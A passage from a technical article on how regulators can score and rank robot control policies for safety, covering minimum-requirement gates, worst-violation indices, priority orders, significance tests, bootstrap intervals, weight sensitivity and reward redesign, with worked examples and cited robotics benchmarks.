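The same happens with the delivery robots. If the Regulator sets a run's score to zero whenever the robot touches a person, F's three bad runs score 0 instead of 0.4 each. F drops from 0.982 to 0.97, just below A. With two touches instead of three it would get 0.98 and win. (CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* use a softer multiplier, which shrinks with each infraction.)

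To rule out this kind of offsetting, the gate has to apply to the policy as a whole. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, describes such a test from the company AgentAI, for robot arms that pick up and place objects in simulation. A policy passes only if it meets all five of these thresholds:

- It succeeds in at least 92% of runs.
- Its average run takes at most 1.1 times as long as a baseline.
- It has no collisions at all.
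- It drops the object in at most 3% of runs.
- It misses its grasp at most 1.2 times as often as the baseline.

ROBOGATE also has a weighted score out of 100, with 30 points for success, 25 for avoiding collisions, 20 for speed, 15 for difficult cases and 10 for a comparison with the baseline. A policy that collides even once anywhere in the test loses all 25 collision points, so it can score at most 75.

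That cap is much weaker than a gate. Kim tested seven vision-language-action models and a scripted controller on 68 scenarios. The controller completed every scenario and scored 76, one point above the cap, so a policy with collisions could almost match it. None of the seven models completed any scenario. One, a fine-tuned version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, still scored 49 because it missed every grasp quickly and without hitting anything. It fails the success threshold, although its score alone makes it look mediocre.

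The collision term also ignores the number of collisions. SmolVLA collided in 66 of the 68 scenarios and the original GR00T N1.6 in 8, and both scored 1. The thresholds and the score also cover different things. Drops and missed grasps have thresholds but no points of their own, and difficult cases have points but no threshold. Kim's deployment guidelines rely on the thresholds, which is safer than relying on the score.

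### What a gate costs

A minimum requirement makes the score drop abruptly at its threshold. In nuPlan, a car whose corner is 0.29 m outside the drivable area gets no penalty, but at 0.31 m it scores zero. Motional allows the 0.3 m because the simulated outline of the car is slightly too large. A regulator similarly needs to allow for sensor error, or some policies will pass or fail because of noise.

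The choice of threshold can decide the outcome. Policy A's closest passes are at 0.25 m. A requirement to stay at least 0.2 m from people accepts A and rejects B. A requirement of 0.3 m rejects both, leaving the Regulator with no policy to approve and no ranking of the two. *FLoRA* (Xiong, Eappen and Jagannathan, 2025) lists thresholds for time to collision, acceleration and steering among the difficult parts of writing driving rules by hand. Its program instead learns the rules and thresholds from recorded driving. But the recordings contain only good driving, so the learned rules and thresholds reflect what drivers normally do, which may be stricter or looser than what safety requires.

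Like the worst value, a no-contact gate favours suppliers who send fewer runs. It means little unless the Regulator fixes the number of runs each supplier must send and the conditions for those runs.

Finally, a gate gives a Designer no reason to do better than the minimum. To reward further improvement, the Regulator can also keep a weighted term for the same rule. Both driving benchmarks, for example, combine a collision gate with a weighted term for time to collision.

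### An exception that opened the gates

Strict minimum requirements sometimes need exceptions. Version 2 of NAVSIM counts a planner as having passed a check if the human driver in the recording failed it. This makes sense when the human had to break the rule, for instance to get around an obstacle.

Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found a case where the exception swallowed the rule. They tested NAVSIM 2.2 with a deliberately bad planner called Ignore-All, which drives straight ahead and receives no information about other road users. In one software set-up, based on the public specification, the results over 12,146 scenes were:

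| | Score with the fault | Score with the faulty step bypassed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore-All | 79.6 | 13.3 |
| Replay of the human driver | 74.0 | 88.9 |
| PDM-Closed, a planner that sees traffic | 67.1 | 86.2 |

A numerical fault in a step that estimates the car's speed put the simulated paths far off the road, by a median of 68 km for Ignore-All and 7 km for the human driver. The human's path then failed the checks on drivable area, direction and lane keeping in almost every scene, so the exception let every planner pass them, and the other terms decided the ranking. Ignore-All even had fewer at-fault collisions than the human replay (4.9% of scenes against 10.7%), probably because there is little to hit that far from the road.

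When Wei and colleagues replaced only the numerical solver and left the exception in place, the blind planners again came last on a separate set of 450 scenes. So the exception didn't cause the fault, though it did turn shared failures into passes. They recommend that evaluators report how often an exception overrides a failure. Here the rate was above 99%, which would have been hard to overlook. They also recommend running a blind policy through any scoring system, since a policy that can't see people should never come first on safety. A regulator could run this check cheaply for delivery robots.

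### Scoring each run by its worst violation

Gates need a threshold for every requirement that the Regulator refuses to trade off. SafeVLA-Bench instead avoids trade-offs within a run through Fan and colleagues' severity index, which counts only the largest normalised shortfall in each run, as STL does for "and", then averages these values over all runs.

The method can select R, the balanced policy that no choice of weights could select. P and Q each score 1 because they reach a severe anchor in every run, while R scores 0.6 because its shortfall is 0.6 on both rules.

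It does so by ignoring everything in a run except the worst violation, and the effect can be the opposite of caution. Policies D and E from the discussion of adding scores show how. D passes a person at 0.25 m in 10 runs (shortfall 0.5) and reaches 2.5 m/s in 10 other runs (shortfall 1). E does both together in 10 runs. Their mean worst-rule shortfalls are

- D: (10 × 0.5 + 10 × 1) / 100 = 0.15
- E: (10 × 1) / 100 = 0.10

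E looks safer because its close passes disappear behind its speeding. A weighted sum at least treats D and E as equal.

A designer also gets no credit for fixing anything but the worst violation. If a robot touches a person while driving at 2.5 m/s, the contact and speed rules both have a shortfall of 1, and slowing the robot to 1.5 m/s leaves the run's score at 1 unless the contact is eliminated too. In SafeVLA-Bench, a robot arm that touches itself, however lightly, gets a 1, so nothing else in that run can affect the result. Fan and colleagues describe this value as a warning signal, not a measured depth.

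How long an object stays out of place doesn't affect the index either; only its largest displacement does. When a robot pushed an object it should have left alone, the object typically stayed more than 5 mm out of place for 42 to 47 control steps. Fan and colleagues say the index is neither a cumulative measure of harm nor a certificate of real-world risk.

The index helps separate deep violations from frequent ones. Among the nine policies on the kitchen tasks, π0 had the smallest share of runs that succeeded unsafely (12.3%) but the worst severity index (0.318). For π0.5 the figures were 19.8% and 0.195, the best index of the nine. This is partly because π0 succeeded in only 32.4% of runs, so it had few successes that could be unsafe, while the index also covers failed runs. But π0's violations were also deeper. Dividing each policy's index by its share of unsafe runs, successful or not,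 gives an average worst shortfall per unsafe run of 0.57 for π0 and 0.40 for π0.5.

### Priority orders

Some regulators may not want to trade distance from people against speed at all. They can instead use a priority order, comparing policies on the most important rule first and looking at the next rule only to break a tie. Roboticists have long used such orders to control machines with several tasks. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (Jia and How, 2026) cites several examples, including the "rulebooks" that Andrea Censi and co-authors proposed for self-driving cars in 2019.

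If the distance rule has top priority and is measured by mean shortfall, B wins by 0.01 to 0.02. B's speeding and fast turning don't affect this result, and wouldn't even if B did both in every run.

#### Ties and tolerances

Measured averages are almost never exactly equal, so under a strict priority order, the first rule alone usually determines the ranking. The usual remedy is for the Regulator to treat two results as tied when they differ by no more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.01 on Rule 1, A and B tie on that rule, and A wins on the speed rule.

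Tolerances bring their own trouble. Take three more invented policies and a tolerance of 0.01 on Rule 1:

| | Mean shortfall, Rule 1 | Mean shortfall, Rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy U | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Policy V | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Policy W | 0.02 | 0.10 |

U and V tie on Rule 1, and V beats U on Rule 2. W beats V in the same way. But U and W differ by 0.02 on Rule 1, which is too much for a tie, so U beats W and the three comparisons form a cycle.

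Jia and How avoid the circle by measuring the tolerance from the best candidate. They keep every candidate within 0.01 of the best on Rule 1, then use Rule 2 to choose among them. With all three policies present, U is best on Rule 1, W is eliminated because it is more than 0.01 behind, and V wins on Rule 2. If U's supplier withdraws, V becomes the best on Rule 1, and W is close enough to remain and wins on Rule 2. The choice between V and W therefore depends on whether U is included, much as adding Policy C changed the order of A and B on a scale that ran from worst to best.

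#### Imitating a priority order with weights

If each rule can only be kept or broken, weights can reproduce a priority order exactly. For example, a run could earn 4 points for keeping Rule 1, 2 for Rule 2 and 1 for Rule 3. Keeping only Rule 1 would earn 4 points and keeping only Rules 2 and 3 would earn 3, so keeping the lower rules can't make up for breaking Rule 1. This works for any number of rules if each weight is larger than the sum of all lower weights.

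This no longer holds once the Regulator averages over runs. Suppose retraining raises the satisfaction rate on Rule 1 by one percentage point and lowers the rate on Rule 2 by three. The weighted average gains 4 × 0.01 = 0.04 and loses 2 × 0.03 = 0.06, so the score falls, although a priority order would count the change as an improvement. The two methods also rank A and B differently. B keeps the distance rule in 99% of runs and A in 96%, so a priority order on satisfaction rates puts B first. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, A scores 6.54 and B scores 5.86, so the weighted average puts A first.

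Larger weights can fix this if the Regulator knows the smallest possible difference on the higher rule and the largest possible difference on the lower ones. With 100 runs, unequal satisfaction rates differ by at least 0.01 and at most 1, so weights of 10,201, 101 and 1 reproduce the priority order. For 1,000 runs, the weights would have to be about 1,002,001, 1,001 and 1. Mean shortfalls can differ by arbitrarily small amounts, so no fixed weights reproduce the priority order for them in every case.

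### An experiment with fixed weights and a priority order

Jia and How compared the two approaches by using each to choose a robot's path. They started from trained policies that propose several paths at once and adjusted the proposals without retraining the networks. In the main experiment, a delivery robot had to reach front doors in a simulated town. The higher priority was to avoid steps of 10 cm or more, which the robot might not be able to climb, and the lower priority was to stay off lawns.

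Let g be the cost of a path for steps and f its cost for lawns. The gradients ∇g and ∇f are the directions in which each cost rises fastest, so moving the path against ∇f reduces its lawn cost. The method repeatedly moves the path a small distance against the direction

∇f + λ∇g, with λ = max(0, (φ − ∇f·∇g) / |∇g|²)

Here φ is the reduction in step cost that the method currently requires, and it is zero when the path has no step cost. If avoiding the lawn already reduces the step cost enough, λ is zero and the path moves off the lawn. If avoiding the lawn would push the robot towards a kerb, λ grows just enough to prevent that, at least for small moves. A weighted sum uses a fixed number in place of λ.

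The program then chooses among 16 adjusted paths. It keeps those with nearly the lowest step cost, from those keeps the ones with nearly the lowest lawn cost, and finally prefers paths that make more progress towards the door.

Jia and How selected 60 deliveries, all of which had a route along the pavement that the robot could manage. On 55 of them the straight line crossed a lawn, and on 43 it met a step of at least 10 cm. To tune the weighted sum, they tried 12 settings on seven deliveries and ran the best three on all 60. The figures are averages over three repeats:

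| | Original policy | Weighted sum, three settings | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliveries completed, of 60 | 44.3 | 49.7–51.0 | 56.0 |
| Deliveries stuck at a step | 12.0 | 5.7–8.3 | 2.0 |
| Deliveries without driving on a lawn | 17.3 | 22.3–23.0 | 49.3 |
| Average distance on lawns | 9.24 m | 6.34–6.84 m | 2.60 m |
| Average distance driven | 27.2 m | 27.4–27.7 m | 36.9 m |

The priority order did better on both requirements but added about 9 m of driving per delivery. With only the final selection step and no path adjustments, completed deliveries rose to 48.0 and lawn driving fell to 7.01 m, so most of the gain came from the adjustments. A wider search might have found better weights, since this one used only 12 settings and seven deliveries.

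Jia and How attribute the gap to trip length, which varied from 9 to 66 m. A long trip can add up much more lawn cost than a short one, so a weight that puts steps first on a short trip may not do so on a long one, which is again the problem of the largest possible difference. The robot also failed in 12 of 180 attempts. In three of these, it moved to a spot that looked good on both costs and then couldn't climb back onto the pavement, which shows a limit of applying priorities only to the next few metres.

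Where the costs varied less, a fixed weight did about as well. On eight LIBERO tasks, a robot arm had to keep its load away from certain things (lower priority) and avoid hitting the table or other solid objects (higher priority). The priority order succeeded in 81% of runs and the tuned weighted sum in 78%, a difference within the variation between repeats. The two methods were also practically equal on both costs.

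Another test measured how hard it was to find the right weight. A robot arm had to guide a rod through chosen gaps between six posts. Jia and How varied the weight on avoiding the posts from 0.001 to 1,000 in factors of ten. The weighted sum reached 100% success only at a weight of 1. Success was 35% at the lowest weight and 90% at weights of 10 and above, where the arm avoided the posts but no longer followed the chosen route. The priority method has its own setting for how quickly the higher-priority cost must fall, and the method reached 100% success at every value tested from 0.1 upwards.

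The best weight also changed with the size of each adjustment. When adjustments were four times as large, a weight of 1 gave 56% success and a weight of 0.1 gave 73%. The priority method fell to 75%, barely better than the best fixed weight, but it didn't require a search for a new weight.

In a simpler example with three priorities (walls, then lawns, then path length), the robot avoided hitting walls in all 200 trials with only 5 of 20 pairs of weights. With weights of 30 for walls and 3 for lawns, the weighted sum did about as well as the priority order. With the lawn weight raised to 10, the robot hit a wall in 189 trials.

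These experiments concern how a robot chooses its next path, while the Regulator ranks finished policies from averages over many runs. The lesson about weights still applies to the Regulator, because it depends on how much the measurements can vary. But the better results of the priority order don't show that a regulator should use a priority order to rank policies.

### The example under each method

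With F included, the methods disagree about which of the three invented policies is best:

| Method | Policy A | Policy B | Policy F | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted score (higher is better) | 0.978 | 0.938 | 0.982 | F |
| No-contact gate, then weighted score | 0.978 | rejected | rejected | A |
| Mean worst-rule shortfall (lower is better) | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.03 | F |
| Priority order, mean shortfall on distance first (lower is better) | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 | B |

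The gate and the priority order both put people first, but the gate favors A and the priority order favors B. The gate depends on the deepest violation, and only B and F touched anyone. The priority order uses an average, in which A's four passes at half depth outweigh B's single touch. If the Regulator squares the shortfalls before averaging, A and B tie at 0.01 on distance and the speed rule decides for A. The result therefore depends on how the first criterion is measured as well as on the order of the criteria.

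The worst-rule score also ranks A above B, but hardly because of the touch, which contributes only 0.01 of B's 0.33. Speeding and turning contribute the rest. No run in the example breaks more than one rule, so taking the worst rule in each run gives the same result as adding all the shortfalls with equal weights. Because touches add so little, F gets the best result of the three. Its three touches contribute 0.03, less than A's fast corners alone contribute to A's score.

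A regulator who considers any contact unacceptable should make avoiding contact a separate rule. That rule can be a minimum requirement, with the weighted score used to rank the policies that meet it. It can also be the first criterion in a priority order, which would rank A first, B second and F third. If A is no longer an option, the priority order still ranks B above F, but neither meets the minimum requirement.

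## Comparing two policies by their scores

With the experts' weights, Policy A scores 0.040 higher than Policy B, and Policy F scores 0.004 higher than A. Another 100 runs of each policy would give slightly different scores, and so would another panel of experts. Before the Regulator acts on a gap, it should check whether the gap is larger than a change of runs or experts could produce.

### The same starting conditions

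A robot's results can depend heavily on the starting arrangement. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* describes a test of two policies for folding a T-shirt, each run 25 times, with five runs from each of five starting arrangements. The success rates were 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the arrangements and mostly failed from a fourth. If the evaluators had tested one policy mainly on the easy arrangements and the other mainly on the hard ones, they might have concluded that the first was much better.

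Both policies should therefore run from the same list of starting conditions, which a simulator can reproduce exactly. For physical robots, the paper recommends using markings or image overlays to put objects back in the same place, alternating between the policies within one session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. Alternating helps keep changes in the surroundings from affecting only one policy. After the lab was reorganised, one of the shirt-folding policies failed all 8 of its runs from four arrangements where it had earlier succeeded in 13 of 20. If the evaluators had tested the other policy only after the move, they could have mistaken the effect of the move for a difference between the policies.

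Matched starts also allow a run-by-run comparison. The Regulator subtracts one policy's score from the other's for each start and averages the differences. A crowded route is hard for any robot, and this method ensures that it affects both policies equally.

The starting states need checking. Fan and colleagues found that 17 of their 22,500 simulated runs broke a rule in the first frame, before the policy had acted. Twelve of those runs began from the same faulty starting state.

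### How much of a gap is chance

On the distance rule, A has 4 violating runs out of 100 and B has 1. If the two policies were equally likely to break the rule, chance alone would determine how these 5 violating runs were split between them. Fisher's exact test calculates how often randomly dividing all 200 runs into two groups of 100 would split the 5 at least as unevenly as 4 to 1. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.37, so these runs don't show which policy is better at keeping its distance. On the speed rule, with 10 violating runs against 30, the p-value is below 0.001.

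*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* illustrates a Bayesian calculation of the probability that one policy is better than another. A p-value does not give such a probability, so 0.37 is not the probability that the policies are equally good. In the paper's example, two policies for flipping a pancake succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 runs. If every success rate was equally plausible beforehand, the probability that the second policy is better is 0.11. For the distance rule, the same calculation happens to give a probability of 0.11 that A breaks the rule less often than B. With ten times as many pancake runs and the same percentages, there would be hardly any doubt about which policy is better, so the paper recommends that researchers publish the number of runs as well as the percentage.

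If the true violation rates were 4% and 1%, the Regulator would need 400 to 500 runs of each policy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

Policy A touched nobody in 100 runs, but its true rate of touching people may not be zero. If that rate is p, the chance of 100 runs without a touch is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 3%. A rate of one delivery in 33 is therefore still consistent with the recordings. As a rule of thumb, if an event never happens in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n, so the Regulator would need about 3,000 runs without a touch to lower the limit to one in a thousand.

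#### An interval for the score

The score combines several rules, so Fisher's test doesn't apply to it. The bootstrap, a method that reuses the recorded runs, does:

1. Draw 100 runs at random from A's 100, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. Do the same for B.
3. Compute both scores from the drawn runs and subtract one from the other.
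4. Repeat this 10,000 times and keep the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

If the policies ran from matched starts, the Regulator draws starts instead and takes both policies' runs from each.

The interval for A's lead over B is about 0.02 to 0.06, so the lead is probably not due to chance. The interval for F's lead over A is about −0.02 to 0.03, so another 100 runs of each could easily put A ahead.

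The Regulator should draw whole runs, not single time steps, because successive steps add little new information. A robot that is speeding now will almost certainly still be speeding a tenth of a second later. A one-minute run recorded at ten steps a second has 600 steps, and if they were all alike, an interval based on steps would be about 24 times too narrow (the square root of 600). In SafeVLA-Bench, a pushed object typically stayed out of place for more than 40 steps, so counting steps would turn one push into more than 40 violations. Drawing whole runs also keeps together violations that happened in the same run.

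Sometimes even a single run is too small a unit to draw. Five attempts to fold a shirt from the same starting arrangement tend to end the same way, so 25 runs from five arrangements are less informative than 25 runs from 25 different arrangements. In that case it is safer to draw whole arrangements, each with all its runs.

The bootstrap also can't produce an event that is missing from the recordings, so none of the 10,000 draws contains a touch by A. The Regulator can test the effect of such touches separately. If A touched people in 3% of runs, its penalty would rise by 0.6 × 0.03 = 0.018, and its lead over B would shrink from 0.040 to 0.022.

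### Stopping early

Runs on physical robots are slow and expensive, so evaluators want to stop as soon as the result is clear. But if they compute an ordinary p-value after every run and stop the first time it drops below 0.05, they will declare a winner in far more than 5% of comparisons between equally good policies, because each check is another chance for random variation to produce a low p-value.

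Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, present a test called N-SCORE that stays valid however often the evaluator looks. It works for any score between 0 and 1. The evidence that a new policy beats an old one starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the evaluator updates it:

new evidence = old evidence × (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ is the new policy's score, r₀ is the old policy's, and ξ is a number from 0 to 1 that the method sets using only earlier runs. If r₁ = 0.9, r₀ = 0.4 and ξ = 0.5, the evidence grows by a quarter. The evaluator declares the new policy better when the evidence reaches 20. If the new policy is no better, the evidence doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20.

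Snyder and colleagues applied this to recordings from an earlier study, which had compared pretrained policies with policies trained from scratch on five simulated and five physical tasks. They counted how many runs each test would have needed, using either plain success or partial credit for completed subtasks:

| | Simulated runs | Physical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of runs | 2,000 | 500 |
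| Success or failure, STEP | 1,280 | 376 |
| Success or failure, N-SCORE | 1,488 | 388 |
| Partial credit, N-SCORE | 598 | 286 |
| Partial credit, WSR | 604 | 260 |

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) presents STEP, a test for success-or-failure results, while WSR is an older general method. Using partial credit with N-SCORE reduced the number of simulated runs by 70% and physical runs by 43%. WSR needed about as few runs, so the savings in this study came from stopping early and from the finer score, not from anything particular to N-SCORE. On another set of recordings, N-SCORE separated four policies in 1,419 runs, while WSR used 1,881 and still couldn't separate two of them.

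A weighted safety score for a single run also lies between 0 and 1, provided the weights add up to one, so a regulator could use the same test. Using these scores would save few runs when comparing A and B. Most of their runs have few or no violations and score close to 1, so the evidence for A would grow by only 3 or 4% per pair. Even with ξ at its maximum, the evidence would take about 85 pairs to reach 20.

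Snyder and colleagues point out that the guarantee requires independent runs under unchanged conditions. The Regulator also has to fix the weights before the first run. A comparison that ends after 30 runs provides very little evidence about rare collisions, so a policy that has to meet a no-contact requirement still needs its full number of runs. Any comparison of worst values also needs the full number.

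When comparing more than two policies, the Regulator also has to allow for the number of comparisons. Four policies make six pairs, and if each comparison has a 5% risk of error, the risk of at least one error is higher. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by six.

### Where the ranking flips

None of these tests covers the choice of weights. The simplest check is to work out which weights would reverse the order. B overtakes A when its weighted shortfalls add up to less than A's:

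0.01·w₁ + 0.12·w₂ + 0.20·w₃ < 0.02·w₁ + 0.02·w₂ + 0.04·w₃

This simplifies to w₁ > 10·w₂ + 16·w₃. With the experts' weights, the left side is 0.6 and the right side is 4.6, so small changes to the weights would not reverse A's lead. Dropping either the speed rule or the turning rule would still leave A ahead.

The condition is easier to judge in the experts' own points, which were 100 for a touch, 50 for severe speeding and 17 for severe turning:

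| | B overtakes A | A overtakes F |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | w₁ > 10·w₂ + 16·w₃ | w₁ > 2·w₂ + 4·w₃ |
| Points for a touch, others unchanged | more than 772 | more than 168 |
| Severe speeding runs as bad as one touch (now 2) | more than 15 | more than 3.4 |
| Share of all possible weightings | 1 in 187 | 1 in 15 |

F's lead over A depends on which expert the Regulator listens to and which runs it happened to receive. The second expert in the earlier disagreement gave severe speeding only 10 points. If that expert also gives turning 17 points, the right side is 2 × 10 + 4 × 17 = 88, which is less than the 100 points for a touch, so A comes first.

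Putting more weight on distance from people helps B, even though B hit somebody, because B has the lower mean shortfall on that rule. How shortfalls are scaled can matter more than the weights. If they are squared, the policies tie on distance and A is still better on speed and turning, so B can't come out ahead with any positive weights.

#### Why the share of weightings isn't a probability

In the last row of the table, all sets of three weights that add up to one are treated as equally likely. These sets form a triangle, and the ones that favour B fill one corner of it. The corner extends 1/11 of the way along one side and 1/17 of the way along the other, so it covers 1/187 of the area. A scores better under the remaining 99.5% of the sets, but this is not the probability that A is safer.

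But nobody chooses weights at random, and reasonable weights can fall within a small share of the possible ones. For example, an expert might consider a touch 50 times as bad as severe turning, and severe speeding 3 times as bad as severe turning. The condition becomes 50 > 10 × 3 + 16 × 1 = 46, so this expert's weights favour B. The share also depends on the anchors. Moving the speed anchor to 2.0 m/s changes the share from 1 in 187 to 1 in 357, with the same robots and recordings.

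The calculation also treats the measured shortfalls as exact, but the distance results depend on five violating runs. In about 28% of bootstrap draws, A does at least as well as B on distance, so almost no weights favour B. The Regulator can compute the flip point for every draw and publish the range of flip points alongside the interval for the score.

#### Testing several weight profiles

When a score has many weights, evaluators often try a few alternative sets of them. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) scores robot systems on whether they stay under control, for example by using only the functions they have permission to use and obeying a human who intervenes. Of its 22 weights, 18 apply to single measurements and four apply to the families that group those measurements (use of capabilities, recovery from faults, behaviour after software upgrades, and accountability).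 The weights at each level are equal by default, and Qin and colleagues acknowledge that these weights are not empirically calibrated. They recommend computing the ranking under at least three weight profiles (equal, capability-heavy and accountability-heavy) and flagging any change of order.

The four simulated systems kept the same order under all three profiles tested in 125 scenarios. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test used a recovery-heavy profile in place of the accountability-heavy one. Extra weight on recovery could hardly change the order, since all four systems had recovery scores between 0.997 and 1.000. The test also varied only the four family weights and left the other 18 equal.

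The published family scores are enough to work out the flip points:

| | Capabilities | Recovery | Upgrades | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System in second place | 0.867 | 1.000 | 0.520 | 0.504 |
| System in third place | 0.641 | 1.000 | 0.333 | 0.568 |

The third-place system beats the second-place system only on accountability. If the other three families have equal weights, it moves up to second when accountability gets more than 68% of the total weight. The winning system keeps first place unless recovery gets about 99%. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the family weights, and the weights at which it changes show this more clearly than three profiles can.

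### When the measure changes the ranking

Before any weighting, the choice of what to count can reorder the policies. Fan and colleagues scored 27 policy-benchmark entries in four ways: the success rate, the safety rate (runs without a violation), the share of all runs that succeeded unsafely, and the severity index, which averages the worst shortfall in each run. These are the ranks of some of the policies, with 1 the best:

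| | Success | Safety rate | Unsafe successes | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LIBERO, 18 policies** | | | | |
| MolmoAct2 | 1 | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| VLA-Adapter | 3 (tied) | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| π0-FAST | 16 | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| OpenVLA-7B | 18 | 13 | 1 | 16 |
| **RoboCasa-365, 9 policies** | | | | |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1 | 1 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| RLDX-1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| π0 | 9 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Unlike in the other columns, policies that fail often score better in the unsafe-success column. OpenVLA-7B and π0 rank first on it and last on success, while Xiaomi-Robotics-1 ranks last on it mostly because it succeeds so often. Among the five kitchen policies that shared its starting states, success rates ranged from 43% to 82%, but the unsafe share of successes stayed between 45.5% and 47.5%. For a regulator ranking policies on safety, that share or the safety rate is a better measure.

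Ranks can also make small differences look large. The six safest kitchen policies have safety rates between 50.1% and 53.1%. With 900 runs per policy, a 95% interval extends about 3 points either way, so Xiaomi-Robotics-1's sixth place is weak evidence that it is less safe than RLDX-1, which ranks first. The two policies also ran from different starting states. Xiaomi-Robotics-1's lead in success rate, 81.9% against 68.3% for the runner-up, is much too large to be due to chance.

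The rankings also depend on the limits set in the rules. Fan and colleagues recomputed the rankings with six moderate changes to the limits, and the average Kendall's tau between the new and old orders was 0.84. But in 33 of the 90 comparisons the change affected no policy's result, so the order couldn't change. In the other 57, tau averaged 0.75, and the top policy stayed the same in 39 of them. Raising the force limit from 200 N to 500 N changed which policy had the best safety rate in all five groups of tasks. Success has the same weakness, as Mensah and Kress-Gazit note, since a benchmark's designers have to decide how close to the target counts as success.

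### What to report

A reader should be able to recompute the score with different weights and see whether the conclusion holds. For this, a report on two policies needs:

- **The results for each rule.** These are the number of runs, the number of violating runs, the mean shortfall and the worst value, along with any rules that the evaluator dropped because they didn't apply.
- **The scales.** Each rule needs its exact wording, limit and severe anchor, and the curve between them if it isn't a straight line.
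- **The weights and who set them.** The report should give each expert's points as well as the final weights, and state whether the experts had seen any results beforehand.
- **The conditions of the runs.** *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* asks for the starting conditions, how they relate to those in the training data, and whether the evaluators alternated between the policies or tested them on different days.
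- **Intervals.** The score difference needs one, and so does each rule. For an event that never happened, the report should give the upper limit on its rate.
- **The flip points.** For A and B, the report would state that the order reverses if one touch is as bad as more than 15 runs at 2.5 m/s, with the ratio between speeding and turning unchanged.
- **A description of the failures.** In the sample report in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs, too close to call. One mostly failed to grasp the bar or dropped it, while the other always picked it up but sometimes put it in the wrong place or moved away from the tray.

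## Using the score to change the reward and retrain

More than half of Policy B's penalty comes from speeding, so a Designer who wants to raise B's score should start there. The score can't train the policy by itself, though, because it is one number for 100 finished runs, and B learned to drive from a reward at every step.

### Why the score is not yet a reward

If each run lasts a minute and the policy acts ten times a second, 100 runs contain 60,000 actions. A learning algorithm that received only the final score of 0.938 couldn't identify which of those actions had lowered it. Scoring each run separately gives one score for every 600 actions. Algorithms can learn from a score given only at the end of a run, as they do in board games, but they usually need many more runs than they would with feedback at every step.

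A simple alternative is to reward the robot with its margin at each step, but this can favour runs that break the rule. Standard reinforcement learning maximises the sum of the rewards, while the robustness of an "always" rule is the smallest margin. At speeds of 1.2, 1.4, 1.7 and 1.3 m/s, the margins under a 1.5 m/s limit add up to 0.4, so the robot gets a positive total despite exceeding the limit at the third step. It could offset speeding at some steps by moving slowly at others.

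Penalising only the excess speed at each step prevents this. The penalty then grows with duration, so a minute at 1.7 m/s costs 600 times as much as a tenth of a second, although the safety score treats the two alike. A Designer who wants the step penalties to add up to exactly the score's penalty can charge only for new extremes. If w is the rule's weight and mₜ is the largest normalised shortfall in the run so far, the penalty at step t is

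w · (mₜ − mₜ₋₁)

For example, if the speeds are 1.4, 1.7, 1.9 and 1.8 m/s and the severe anchor is 2.5 m/s, the largest shortfall so far is 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The penalties are therefore w times 0, 0.2, 0.2 and 0. Their sum, 0.4 · w, equals the run's penalty in the score.

This requires a policy whose input includes the worst value so far and an algorithm that doesn't discount later rewards. It also exposes a weakness of the score. Once the robot has touched one person in a run, touching another adds no penalty. Penalizing every violating step is probably better for training, even though the total penalty no longer matches the score.

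### Revising the reward by hand

The Designer can edit the reward in response to the Regulator's findings, as Sakano and colleagues did for their racing-game car and their small wheeled robot. They trained both policies with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm.

#### The racing game

The car drives one lap of a Mario Kart circuit without opponents. Conditions are the same every time, and the runs differ only because the policy chooses its actions partly at random.

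The original reward had four terms: progress past checkpoints, a penalty for standing still, staying on the road, and lap time. None of them discouraged speeding, and most runs broke the speed limit. Nearly all runs also broke the track rule, which requires a car that leaves the track to return within 60 time steps, even though the reward had a term for staying on the road.

The designers added a penalty that grows with excess speed and raised the penalty for long periods off the track. The speed penalty conflicted with the lap-time penalty, which encourages fast driving. The regulators decided that safety mattered more than timing, so the designers relaxed the lap-time penalty. Even so, the share of runs that stayed within *SAFE-SMART*'s lap-time limit of 1,100 time steps rose from 86% to 100%.

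#### The TurtleBot3

The TurtleBot3 has to reach a random target in a simulated 5 by 5 m area with obstacles. It drives at a constant speed and chooses among five turning rates. Its inputs are 24 laser distance readings, its heading and the distance to the target. The original reward had a term for facing the target, a penalty for getting too close to obstacles, and a large final reward for success or penalty for failure.

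There were three rules. After turning sharply, the robot must return to gentle turning within 50 time steps and keep to it for at least 5 steps. It must reach the target within 800 steps. If it comes within 0.5 m of an obstacle, it must move away within 50 steps. The designers added a small penalty for changes in angular acceleration to discourage jerky turns. They also raised the penalty for being close to obstacles.

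These are the satisfaction rates for ROVER's six rules:

| Rule | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limit (game) | 30% | 83% | 53 |
| Stay on Track (game) | 8% | 99% | 91 |
| Wait to Accelerate (game) | 87% | 95% | 8 |
| No Sharp Turns (robot) | 9% | 36% | 27 |
| Timed Completion (robot) | 18% | 54% | 36 |
| Don't Linger (robot) | 45% | 67% | 22 |
| Mean | 32.8% | 72.3% | 39.5 |

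#### Checking the results

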